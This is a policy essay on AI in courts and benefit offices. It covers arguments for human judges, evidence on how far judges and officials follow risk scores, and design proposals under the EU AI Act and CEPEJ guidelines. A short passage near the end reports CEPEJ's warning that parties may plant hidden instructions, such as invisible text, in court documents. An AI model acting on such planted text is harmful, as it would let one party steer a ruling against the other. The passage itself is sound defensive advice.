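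Judges bear only limited personal responsibility for their rulings. American judges are immune from damages claims over them, and litigants can seldom question judges about how they reached a decision. A litigant usually gets a named person who has heard the arguments, given reasons and put their reputation behind them. That still has some value, particularly to a person going to prison. For a parking fine, most people would probably settle for a correct decision and an office that refunds fines imposed by mistake.

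### Judgment by someone who could stand in the same place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make the argument that depends least on what machines can do. They expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken as the technology improves, so they base their case on democratic equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that judge and judged could in principle change places, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. A machine can't go to prison or lose its children, so they argue that it shouldn't impose either on a person, however accurate it is. They would accept robot judges once robots could also be defendants.

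*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that imagining oneself in another's place makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. But a program could be lenient, for example by recommending shorter sentences for offenders who repent. The claim is more plausible if mercy also requires that the person showing it could have needed it.

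In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For instance, people may want judges to be liable to be judged themselves because this discourages cruelty. If a program could be made reliably humane by other means, it would not need to be liable to judgment for that purpose.

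Human courts also treat people as less than equals when rulings take too long or depend on chance. India's courts had a backlog of about 30 million cases and Brazil's had 100 million, according to figures Tasioulas cites from the legal technology writer Richard Susskind. Someone who waits years for a ruling, or loses an asylum case because of which judge was free that day, benefits little from having a human judge.

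Delay and inconsistency are serious problems, but they don't refute the argument. A state could hire more judges, or use software to help them work faster. A stronger objection is that human judges often can't change places with the people they judge either. A citizen who hears asylum cases is unlikely ever to seek asylum, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to be evicted. The argument is strongest for criminal juries, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use as their main example, and weaker for a professional judge deciding a dispute between two companies.

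### California's rule on refusing medical care

California's Senate Bill 1120 is a useful test of which arguments lawmakers act on outside the courts. The law has been in force since January 2025 and covers health insurers' decisions on whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may use AI to review requests, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

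The ban seems mainly intended to prevent grave mistakes, because it covers only outcomes that could harm the patient. A mistaken refusal could leave a cancer untreated, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. The rule about group data addresses unusual patients. A professional board can also hold a licensed physician accountable. Role-reversibility explains little here, because the law's criterion for reviewers is medical competence.

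California already barred insurers' employees without the right medical qualifications from refusing a request as medically unnecessary. The new law treats software much like an unqualified employee, which suggests that the ban could lapse if regulators ever decided a program was qualified.

But insurers also have a conflict of interest, because they save money when they refuse care. Software lets them refuse requests with little effort, and they choose its settings. A more accurate program wouldn't remove that incentive. Physicians are a safeguard only if they really consider each request, and the insurer employs or pays them.

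Other restrictions reflect different concerns:

| Reason for keeping a person | A rule it helps to explain | If machines improve |
|---|---|---|
| Grave mistakes | Canada's requirement that a person decide at Levels III and IV | Lapses if software makes fewer serious mistakes in real cases |
| Unforeseen cases | Germany's exclusion of discretionary decisions in section 35a | Mostly lapses if software uses discretion well |
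| The reasons behind a ruling | France's rule against algorithms that revise their own rules without control | Lapses if tests can show what determined the result |
| Someone to answer | Spain's requirement that a judge validate a draft and take responsibility | Partly remains |
| Judgment by an equal | Trial by jury, though this wasn't its original purpose | Remains |

Lawmakers rarely give a single reason for a rule, so these matches between rules and reasons are approximate. China's Supreme People's Court has ruled out AI decisions however advanced the technology becomes, so its rule can't depend on accuracy. It probably doesn't depend on democratic equality either, so the most likely reason is responsibility for the ruling.

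### Which reasons would outlast better machines

Only the arguments from personal responsibility and equality could support a permanent bar. Both concern what someone owes the person being judged, and people can often waive what they are owed. A landlord and a tenant who would rather have a program's answer this week than a judge's next year don't obviously wrong anyone by choosing it. For disputes like theirs, the arguments support a right to a human judge more than a ban on machines. The choice must be free, though, and a tenant's choice isn't very free if she accepts a program because she can't wait for a judge.

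A criminal trial is different because the public also has an interest in who punishes people in its name. A defendant's consent doesn't remove that interest, so the case for permanently barring machines from deciding is strongest in criminal trials.

The case for human judges is also strong when the law doesn't settle the outcome. If two outcomes are equally defensible, there is no single right answer for a more accurate program to find. Somebody has to choose between competing values, and citizens can influence that choice by arguing about who becomes a judge. Posner wants a person to decide these cases "so we can argue about it", the University of Chicago Law School reports. Volokh discusses choosing AI judges by their judicial philosophy, which might preserve some of that debate, but whoever trained the models would gain a great deal of influence over the law.

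Tasioulas warns that people who stop deciding cases may lose the skill, and with it the ability to notice when machines make mistakes. This objection could become stronger as machines improve. A court that used software for nearly all its rulings would have few experienced judges left to hear the appeals. That is a reason to keep some decisions for people even where software does better, but it doesn't determine which ones.

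The public's reluctance to accept decisions from machines is a reason less certain to last. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, believes that people won't accept an unfavourable decision from a machine as readily as from a person, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He may be right about the present, but attitudes could change if people found that the machine was quicker and made fewer mistakes.

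## How far people follow software's advice

Most reasons for keeping a person in charge of a decision hold only if the person really decides. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists have studied it for decades, including in cockpits and hospitals. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of that research found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. Koulu (2020) argues in *Human Control over Automation* that EU policymakers overlooked findings like these when they turned to human oversight as a protection against the dangers of AI.

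American judges have used risk scores in criminal cases for more than twenty years, and the best studies find that judges often disregard the scores. But in some police forces and job centres, officials have accepted nearly all of the software's advice.

### American judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay bail. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when making this decision. If the score was low or moderate, the judge had to order release without payment or give a reason for doing otherwise.

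The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without payment at the first decision, but only 29% were. Judges changed their practice noticeably when the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little, and within a few years judges had gradually returned to their old habits.

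Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in July 2002. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences out of jail and prison. The score was based on facts such as age, employment and criminal record. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it. The two groups were alike in age, criminal record and offence, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Defendants who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where it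 appeared, and they seemed to use it less over time.

The policy didn't reduce overall imprisonment, because judges became harsher with defendants whose box wasn't ticked. It didn't reduce reoffending either. These findings come from sentences given between 2000 and 2004, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024) kept the main conclusions in the published version of the study. Most of the convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors as well as judges were responding to the score.

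Young people reoffend more, so being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, which the score left out, and this explains some of their departures from it. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points compared with that of older defendants. It actually rose by four.

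Other departures from the software's advice are harder to defend. Virginia's judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores. Albright (2023) found that recommending leniency widened the gap in bail decisions between black and white defendants with identical scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

### The trial in Dane County

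The first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court commissioner, who does a judge's work at the first hearing after an arrest, chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without payment. The Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score each defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula then turned the scores into a recommendation.

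The commissioner saw the recommendation in half of the hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival, which made the allocation essentially random, and the commissioner could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The researchers could also calculate recommendations for the other half, so they knew how often the commissioner agreed with a recommendation without having seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the interim figures.

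| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was harsher than the decision | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, and the effect was larger for some defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports, in a summary of the final results, that when the score for new crime was 5 out of 6, commissioners ordered a signature bond in 58% of hearings without the assessment and 45% with it.

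The assessment made no significant difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Defendants committed new crimes in 28% of the cases where the commissioner had the assessment and 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the score was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones and because the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the commissioner made, mostly by demanding cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

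Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and cite Virginia as evidence that a score's influence can fade. Some older research is more favourable to the scores. A 2019 analysis of 22 studies found that fewer people went to jail or prison after courts adopted them, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

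In a before-and-after comparison, it is easy to credit a score with changes that something else caused. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* examined a reform built around the same score that Dane County uses, and found that most of the change in release conditions came at a step before anyone had completed the assessment.

The review covers mainly American courts and a handful of tools, so it is weak evidence about officials elsewhere.

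### Officials who almost never depart from the tool

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and the program assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the program's level in 95% of cases.

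Wrongly keeping a low risk level can have very serious consequences. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received a negligible or low risk level. That isn't the program's error rate, since most women with a low level are not killed. But an officer could have raised the level in all 55 cases.

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A clerk asked each person questions, and a program sorted people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Those in the third group, rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute should set out which data the job centres collected,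 and the government abandoned the system the following year.

| Tool | Who had the final say | What the person could do | Share of recommendations or results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, recommendation of alternative punishment | Judge | Ignore it without explanation | 44% |
| Dane County, bail recommendation | Court commissioner | Accept, modify or ignore it | 75.5% |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officer | Raise the risk level | 95% |
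| Profiling of the unemployed, Poland | Job centre clerk | Change the assigned group | 99.4% |

### Why judges and officials respond differently

Nobody has run an experiment that compares judges with police officers or clerks using the same tool, so any explanation of the differences between them is partly guesswork. Workload is one possible explanation. Polish clerks had little time to think about each profile, and research on automation bias suggests that people check software's advice less when they are short of time. But judges in large American criminal courts also have heavy caseloads, and they don't reliably follow the advice. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports interviews in which judges in four such courts described mentioning scores selectively, when a score helped them justify a harsh decision and get through their cases. A heavy workload may therefore make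 a score more useful to judges without making them follow it.

Seniority probably matters more. A judge has high status and a legal duty to decide independently, whereas a clerk has a supervisor, and some Polish clerks reportedly feared trouble if they changed a result. Judges also hear from opposing lawyers, who will each point out what the score missed, while a job centre clerk sees little beyond the answers that went into the program.

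Judges who disregard a software score may still be following advice from people they already trust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed many factors, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

People also consider who will be blamed if something goes wrong. Releasing a defendant who then commits a serious crime can end a judge's career, but jailing someone who would have been harmless rarely attracts attention. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable releasing someone, because they could point to it as a second opinion.

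Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provides some support for this. A high score raised the maximum sentence that the guidelines recommended, and a low score left it unchanged. Yet after the state introduced the tool, people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter than expected without it. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely explanation is that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

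The same concern about blame gives a Spanish police officer a reason to leave the score alone. If the officer keeps a low risk level and the woman is attacked, the officer can point to the official rating. An officer who raises the level takes some of the force's limited protection away from other women and has to defend that choice personally.

The form of the output also matters. VioGén and the Polish program each produced a result that stood unless somebody changed it. In Virginia and Dane County, the judge or commissioner had to decide anyway, and the recommendation was one of the things they could consider.

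Virginia's worksheet suggests that a small difference in procedure may affect how often judges follow advice. Judges there had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of sentences complied. A ticked box on the worksheet recommended probation or a shorter sentence, but it only added these to the options that counted as compliant. Judges could therefore reject the recommendation without writing anything, and they did so more than half of the time. The two figures cover different groups of defendants, and the guidelines leave judges a range to choose from, so the need to write an explanation may account for only part of the gap.

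These factors affect some people more than others. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and were sharply divided in their opinions of it. A court-wide average can therefore include both a judge who always follows the score and one who never looks at it.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of a tool's recommendations that the human decision-maker changes or rejects. It is easy to calculate, and a rate close to zero suggests rubber-stamping, but the rate alone doesn't measure how carefully the decision-maker reviewed the recommendations.

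Officials can have the same override rate whether they review a program's recommendations well or badly. Suppose a program recommends an outcome for 1,000 housing-benefit applications and officials change 20 of the recommendations, an override rate of 2%. If the program made exactly 20 mistakes and the officials corrected them all, their review was perfect. If it made 100 mistakes and they corrected 20, they missed 80. They might even have changed 20 correct recommendations and missed every mistake.

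In Dane County, commissioners' decisions matched the software's recommendation in 75.5% of hearings when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that the software decided most cases. People and programs often reach the same answer because the case is easy or because both rely on the same facts.

The Polish figure is much harder to explain as independent agreement. The government had invented the profile categories, so clerks had no settled practice to compare them with, and a clerk and a program judging the same people separately would be unlikely to agree more than 99 times in 100. The low override rate is a good reason to ask how long clerks spent on each case, though it doesn't prove that no clerk ever thought about one. The 95% rate for VioGén probably overstates agreement, because officers who thought a risk level was too high had no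 power to lower it.

An official who knows how the program works can also override it without anyone recording it, by adjusting the answers on the form until it gives the result they want. Stevenson and Doleac looked for this in Virginia by checking whether suspiciously many defendants scored just below the cutoff, or whether defendants on either side of it differed in other ways. They found no evidence of manipulation.

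A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a recent study of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges considered useful facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

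To find out whether a reviewer really decides, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have done without the tool, or how often the reviewer catches its mistakes. They could also inspect how the reviewer reaches decisions, but Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" of officials. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, and the audits cost money. Samaha also argues that rubber-stamping is sometimes justified, for instance when it lets an overworked office make good enough decisions with the resources it has. That argument is stronger for parking permits than for prison sentences, and it requires someone to have checked that the tool's decisions are good.

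### When the advice is a reasoned draft

Nearly all of these studies concern simple points systems, some designed more than two decades ago. A language model can instead give a judge a finished draft, with facts, reasons and citations.

A draft may be harder to resist than a score. A commissioner who sees a score of 5 out of 6 still has to decide what it means for the defendant and explain the result. A draft supplies the explanation too, so the reader has less reason to work through the case. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. But a draft also lets careful readers check its reasons and citations against the file.

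The way a judge asks a question can also affect the answer. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, a judge's account of using these tools, Schlegel warns that a model tends to argue for whatever conclusion the question implies. A judge who leans towards the landlord and asks why the tenant should lose may get persuasive reasons. The judge then feels that an independent source has confirmed the first impression, though the model took that conclusion from the judge's question.

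In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all federal judges could be lower.

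The largest experiment so far took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant for the country's trial courts, and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group got the assistant and training on how to use it, the second got the assistant and only general training on technology and law, and the third got the general training without the assistant. Judges who were trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it.

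That training took six 90-minute sessions and covered how language models work, their biases and tendency to make things up, and why judges must verify the output, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The assistant searched a database of 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, and footnoted its answers with links to the sources. Telkom University adds that the researchers did not report how often the assistant made things up.

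The adoption result suggests that teaching judges about a tool's faults need not discourage them from using it. But using a tool is different from relying on it, since a judge might consult JudgeGPT every day and check every footnote, or consult it once and copy the answer.

An American experiment with law students comes closer to measuring how much false material people accept from software. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 students do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the students' work, but students using o1-preview handed in more invented material than those working without AI. Students using Vincent AI, which drew on a legal database, handed in about as much as those working without AI. The students weren't deciding real cases, and newer models would probably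 do better than o1-preview, which dates from 2024.

### Two federal rulings that skipped review

In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew AI-assisted rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled on a lawsuit by a drug company's investors, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. Errors in the rulings included misquoted state law and the names of people unconnected to the case.

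Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published in October 2025. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of the judge's office. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both offices normally checked citations before releasing a ruling, but these drafts went out before anyone had checked them.

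If the letters are accurate, the usual checks never took place, so the two cases are weak evidence of whether those checks would have caught the errors. They are still worrying, because the rulings went out under the judges' names and readers could not tell that the review was missing. A junior employee had also introduced the software, so a judge who never used a chatbot could still issue its mistakes. It is easier to forget that nobody has checked a draft order when it looks finished at every stage.

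### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Nevada's employment department planned to use AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. A referee holds a hearing on each appeal and writes a ruling. Under the plan, which became public in 2024, a Google system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The department hoped to cut the time needed for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

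A referee would still read every recommendation. If the referee agreed, they would sign it and issue it as the decision. If not, they would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. That investigation could reveal faults in the system, but it would also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, as it is for the police officer using VioGén.

The time saving is also a warning sign, because if the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee doesn't have time to reread the transcript of an hour-long hearing. A referee who conducted the hearing that morning may remember it well enough to notice a mistake, but one with thirty rulings to sign at the end of the week probably won't, particularly if the department measures how many rulings each referee completes.

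If the program misreads the testimony about why a worker left her job, and the referee signs without noticing, the worker may not be able to correct the mistake later. Pasquale cites experts who point out that a Nevada court reviewing the decision cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. The court might therefore have to accept the program's version as the referee's finding of fact.

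## Designing AI tools for judges and officials

A better design than Nevada's would make rejecting a recommendation about as easy as accepting it, and give the referee a reason to look at the evidence. Two European texts deal with such choices. From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for judges as well as systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for public benefits. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are more detailed but aren't binding.

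### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider can't meet this duty just by telling judges to be careful.

Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can surely foresee that some judges will sign drafts without reading them.

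Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software, for example by hiding a draft until the judge has opened the file. It can also specify safeguards for the court to carry out, such as a monthly check of twenty drafts.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

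- (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong. A judge might need to know that the tool often misses documents in very long files.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the screen displays "80%", the judge should know whether that is the landlord's chance of winning or the tool's confidence in its own summary.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
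- (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't affect drafting tools. It requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Point (b) is the weakest part, because people who know about automation bias can still have it. Article 14 also doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. But a supplier would find it hard to prove that people can "effectively" oversee a tool if nobody has tested whether they can.

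### What CEPEJ asks of courts

CEPEJ wants courts to identify a problem first and to consider conventional software before generative AI. If they still choose AI, they should introduce it in phases, starting with administrative work such as copying names and dates from a claim into a template. They should then move on to minutes and routine orders, and compare results with and without the tool. The next phase, which requires a positive evaluation and a plan for going back to the old system, covers case-law research, summaries and, in highly standardised procedures, draft rulings.

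The guidelines suggest piloting AI in payment orders, small claims and standard fines, where all the evidence is in documents. The rent case would qualify if it depended on letters and bank statements, but probably not if a neighbour had to testify about the heating. In cases that affect fundamental rights, involve children or could lead to detention, AI should provide only technical support.

Several recommendations protect the judge's freedom to disagree. The model's output should never be binding, and judges should be able to opt out of suggestions or not follow one without giving specific reasons. Developers should not try to make a model as persuasive as possible. Hobbes had a similar concern about exhortation.

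Some of the guidelines are hard to reconcile with each other or with what courts do. Under one passage, procedural law should determine when the system runs, so that judges needn't activate it. This fits poorly with the right to opt out. Another passage would allow only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Read literally, that excludes the commercial language models courts already use. In CEPEJ's own October 2025 survey of member states, 46% of the 33 respondents reported generative AI in their courts, and about three-quarters of those mentioned standard products such as Copilot and ChatGPT.

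The guidelines also keep novel legal questions away from AI, partly because of technical limits such as difficulty with recent legislation it wasn't trained on. But current models can read a new statute if a judge supplies it. The guidelines give a more lasting reason for keeping constitutional questions away from AI, which is that citizens should decide how they govern themselves.

### Choosing the task and limiting the output

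A court or authority should begin by listing its tasks and deciding for each whether software may do it alone, may only advise on it, or may not be used for it. A list of approved products is not enough. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes the courts' interim policy of October 2025, under which approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A judge may also forbid staff to use an approved product for some of their work.

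Under the AI Act's classification rules, adding a small function to a tool can change whether it counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* places a program that assigns cases by workload and specialisation outside the high-risk category. That could change if the program also assessed whether the court had jurisdiction.

Rules elsewhere may be stricter than the EU's. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that New South Wales bars judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment or proofread a judgment. The EU treats proofreading as exempt from the duties that apply to high-risk AI systems.

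The next step is to limit what the tool shows. In the rent case, it could list everything in the file about whether the tenant wrote to the landlord, without indicating whom to believe. That would comply with CEPEJ's rule against delegating the assessment of evidence and with a similar rule in Italian law. In a benefits office, a tool could calculate a flat housing payment, but for a hardship payment it would only collect the relevant facts.

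These limits add almost no time to each case. They may reduce accuracy, because the tool might have correctly answered a question it wasn't allowed to address. The evidence for the limits is mostly indirect. In New Jersey, the intern who used ChatGPT for a ruling broke the rules of the judge's office, which suggests that a ban alone isn't enough and that the court also has to control which functions its staff can access.

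### Recording a first view

Where the law allows a tool to recommend a result, the judge could record a provisional view before the tool displays its recommendation. One sentence might be enough, such as "The arrears are proved, and any reduction depends on whether she reported the heating."

This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to it. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an AI's answer can cause anchoring by limiting the search for other explanations. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), American judges who said they focused on the details of a case also said they often deferred to the risk score.

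Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, works this way in areas of law he knows well: he sometimes decides the case first and then has AI draft the ruling.

A recorded first view would also provide evidence that a person decided. That matters for the GDPR's test of meaningful human involvement, and it would have shown Colombia's Constitutional Court whether the judge in its ChatGPT case had decided before consulting ChatGPT. A court could also use these records to count how often the recommendation changed a judge's mind, which took a randomised trial to measure in Dane County.

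Experiments on anchoring show that the problem exists, but they do not show that having judges enter their own view before seeing the AI's advice would solve it. A judge might type a careless guess to get past the screen. Another might become attached to their first view and discount good advice, since judges are also prone to confirmation bias.

This takes considerable time, because the judge has to read enough of the file to form a view. An official with sixty applications a day can't do that for each one. The office could instead hide the recommendation in one in twenty cases, chosen at random, and still measure the tool's influence.

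### Arguments for each side, with sources

A tool that gives only one conclusion leaves the judge to work out the opposing case. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, a better tool would set out each side's best argument, with links to the pages of the file or the judgments it relies on. The question put to the model should follow a fixed, neutral template, because a model's output tends to support whatever answer the question implies.

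CEPEJ wants systems to give the specific source of each statement, and suggests matching each of the claimant's arguments with the defendant's reply. Matching them also supports the fair-trial principle that both sides should have an equal chance to influence the result. An official could use a similar layout, with the evidence for granting a benefit beside the evidence for refusing it.

Links make invented cases easier to spot, but don't prevent every error. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on legal databases, made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The companies say the tools have improved significantly since then. Links also don't reveal omissions. A summary can have a correct source for every sentence and still leave out the tenant's letter, so the tool should also list the documents it didn't use.

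Counterfactual explanations, which describe how different facts would have changed a score, may not help judges. The judges interviewed about risk scores also tried these, but they had little effect on their decisions, even after extra training. The study suggests that such explanations may conflict with how judges reason, because judges have to decide on what happened. The EU's Court of Justice recommended a similar explanation for a customer refused a phone contract, but her need is different because she wants to know what to change.

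Parties may also try to manipulate the tool. CEPEJ warns of instructions hidden in court documents, for instance in invisible text. The software should display any hidden text to the judge and never act on it.

Checking sources takes time in every case, and a second set of arguments makes the output longer. Requiring the tool to argue both sides can also mislead, so if the tenant has no real defence, the tool should report that it found none.

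### Adopting a draft

People are tempted to click a button marked "accept". Without the button, the judge would have to open the draft, go through the disputed points and confirm or change each finding. Rejecting a recommendation should take no more steps than accepting it, and should not trigger a report to a supervisor.

The judge would then write a short statement of adoption in their own words, giving the decisive point and the evidence for it. In the rent case, it might read, "I accept that she sent the letter of 3 December, because the landlord answered it." This goes further than Spain's rule that a judge must validate a draft.

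CEPEJ objects to making judges justify a departure from a recommendation. A statement of adoption doesn't conflict with this objection if judges write the same kind of statement whatever they decide. They already have to give reasons for their judgments. For officials, the statement would help to show that they had used their discretion rather than simply following the program.

Virginia's sentencing worksheet is still the best evidence that small procedural burdens matter. Nobody there tested a statement of adoption, though, and it could become a formality, since a judge may paste the same sentence into each file after a hundred similar claims. Courts should therefore check a sample of the statements for identical wording.

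### Keeping a log and telling the parties

The log should record what the tool displayed, when the judge opened it, which sources the judge looked at and what changed between the draft and the final ruling. It should cover staff as well as judges. New South Wales tells judges to require their staff to disclose any use of generative AI.

CEPEJ asks for AI reasoning to be fully traceable, and Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Logging takes the judge no time, but it could threaten judicial independence. A court president might use the logs to put pressure on judges who often depart from the tool's advice. Judges in Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that they worried about their prompts and searches becoming known. The judiciary should therefore control the logs, use combined figures for routine audits, and open individual records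 only for an appeal or a disciplinary case, under rules set in advance.

Countries disagree about whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI. Colombia's guidelines require courts to disclose whether and how they used it in a decision. Judges in New Zealand don't need to disclose their use of a chatbot, and those in England and Wales generally don't need to describe their preparatory work. CEPEJ recognises a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, courts and authorities that use a high-risk system to help decide about people will have to tell those people that they are using it.

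The notice "AI produced the summary of the file, which is attached" would let a tenant see that her letter was missing from the summary. "The court may use AI" is too vague to be useful. Parties already check the summaries produced by the American Arbitration Association's tool. Attaching the summary would probably lead to a round of objections and some delay.

### Learned Hand in American courts

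Learned Hand is an AI tool for courts, named after an American judge. It combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, clerked at a federal appeals court. The company says courts in ten states were using the tool by March 2026. Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work on past cases.

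*California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) describes courts' use of an AI tool, drawing on contracts and emails obtained from the courts. In Los Angeles County, which has a contract worth about $314,000, six judges and their research attorneys use the tool, mostly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a proposed result that a judge can publish before the hearing, giving the parties a chance to argue against it. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are testing the tool under a $10,000 agreement and don't use it for tentative rulings.

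A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the testing uses motions already decided, but the contract also allows testing on live cases. Neither court would say whether the parties know about the testing.

| Feature | Los Angeles pilot, as reported |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tasks | Certain civil motions for now. The contract also allows use on motions to exclude evidence and on challenges to convictions |
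| First view | None reported |
| Sources | Software checks each sentence of an order against the cited sources, according to the company |
| Arguments for each side | None reported as a standard feature |
| Adoption | Judges can edit drafts. No separate statement reported |
| Log | None reported |
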